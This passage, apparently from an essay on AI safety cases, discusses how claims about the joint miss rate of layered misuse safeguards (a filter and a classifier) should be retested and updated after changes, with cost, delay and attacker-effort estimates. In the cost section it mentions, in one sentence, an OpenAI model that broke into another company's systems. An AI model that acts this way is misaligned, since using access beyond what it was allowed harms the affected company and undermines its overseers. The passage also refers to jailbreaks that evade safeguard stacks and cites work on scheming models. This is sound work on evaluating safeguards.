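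A developer who had measured the overlap before the change might have been able to claim 1%. That claim would also fall back to 5% once the new filter replaced the old one, because a lower miss rate can come with many more joint misses, as the retraining of layer B showed. To avoid this temporary loss, the developer can keep the old filter live and run the new one in shadow until the retest is finished. The old claim still applies during that time because the live stack hasn't changed.

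For the retest, the developer runs both layers on 5,000 harmful requests that nobody used to train or adjust them, and both layers miss 38. The measured miss rate is 0.76%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1%. The new claim would read: "With these versions and thresholds, the filter and the classifier together let through at most 1% of harmful biology requests like those in the test set." The case would also list the changes that would invalidate this result, including a new threshold, a supplier's update and a new product that sends requests by a different route.

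Someone still has to read the 38 requests. If most of them concern one toxin, the case needs a separate claim for that toxin. Zero joint misses would also need explaining, since we would expect two independent layers with these miss rates to both miss up to about 15 of the same requests. The new filter might cover the classifier's weaknesses by design, or it might have learned to recognise something about how the testers write.

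Whether 5% is good enough depends on the limit the developer has set. If the limit is 2%, the safety case cannot support a release until someone measures the overlap or one layer's own miss rate falls to 2%. Without overlap data, reducing the filter's miss rate from 10% to 6% does not strengthen the claim, so the rule gives developers a reason to collect that data.

### Cost, urgent fixes and attackers

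Safeguards and safety cases already take substantial resources, and these requirements would add to them. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after one of its models broke into another company's systems adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That overhead comes from running the safeguard, and arguing for its safety takes additional work. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and no company could repeat such a review each time it updates a classifier that changes every day.

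Most changes would not need it. Once the developer has a set of labelled cases, running 5,000 of them through two classifiers is largely automatic. In the example, people would have to read only the 38 joint misses and any cases the old stack caught but the new one missed. Outside reviewers could examine the rules for updating the safety case and a sample of past changes, and leave individual updates to the developer. The duties can also be lighter when a change cannot create new misses.

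| Change | Effect on the claim about joint misses | What the developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| A new blocking rule, with nothing else altered | None | False alarms |
| A stricter threshold on one layer | None, if human reviewers can handle the extra alarms | False alarms and the reviewers' workload |
| A looser threshold, retraining or a supplier's update | Falls back to the lowest miss rate that is still current | All layers, old and new, on the same cases |
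| A new product, route or default setting | Does not cover the new route until tests do | Known harmful requests sent through that route |
| An urgent replacement of a layer | Falls back as above, until a fixed date | A short test at once and the full comparison by that date |

The significance of a change depends on whether the stack could now miss something it used to stop, not on the size of the code edit. Moving a threshold could cause new misses even if it takes only one line, while adding hundreds of patterns to a blocking rule may leave every earlier catch in place.

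Delay is a more serious objection than expense. OpenAI acknowledges that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases, and EconoTimes reports that the company delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards was taking longer. Holding back a new model keeps a possible danger away from the public while evidence is gathered, but a known vulnerability stays open until its repair is deployed. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, spending a month testing the fix could do more harm than deploying an imperfect one.

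The developer can often avoid this choice by adding the new layer and leaving the old one in place. If the new layer only blocks or passes requests, the old claim remains valid from the first day, but users face more false alarms until the retest shows whether the developer can remove the old layer. If the two cannot run together, as when the new layer is a new model, the developer can release quickly under the weaker claim in the last row of the table. If the risk allowed by that claim still exceeds the developer's limit, the developer has to restrict access or accept the risk openly.

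The claim "at most 1%" describes requests like those in the test set, not a deliberate attack. A safety case should therefore make a second claim about the effort needed to defeat the assembled stack, as Clymer and colleagues do. Both claims should be reassessed when a layer changes, because the change can strengthen one and weaken the other. Suppose a new filter lowers the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.8% but lets through a trick that cuts the time needed to evade the stack from 60 days to three. The person who needs 40 answers could then get them in 23 days instead of 80.

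Estimates of effort are uncertain too. Clymer and colleagues call their own risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too many cautious assumptions would burden companies with false warnings. But comparing the old and new stacks is easier than estimating the absolute risk from either. If a red team that used to need 60 days to get through now needs three, the developer can act without knowing how many dangerous users there are.

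Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They accept that a case may merely approve what a company has already decided, a danger engineers call "paper safety". The same could happen with the requirements above if staff copied an old list of dependencies into each new version. An auditor can check for this by picking an entry at random and requesting the layer-off test it implies. If switching off the filter should add 60 joint misses according to the record, but adds 300 in the test, the stack has a dependency that nobody has recorded.
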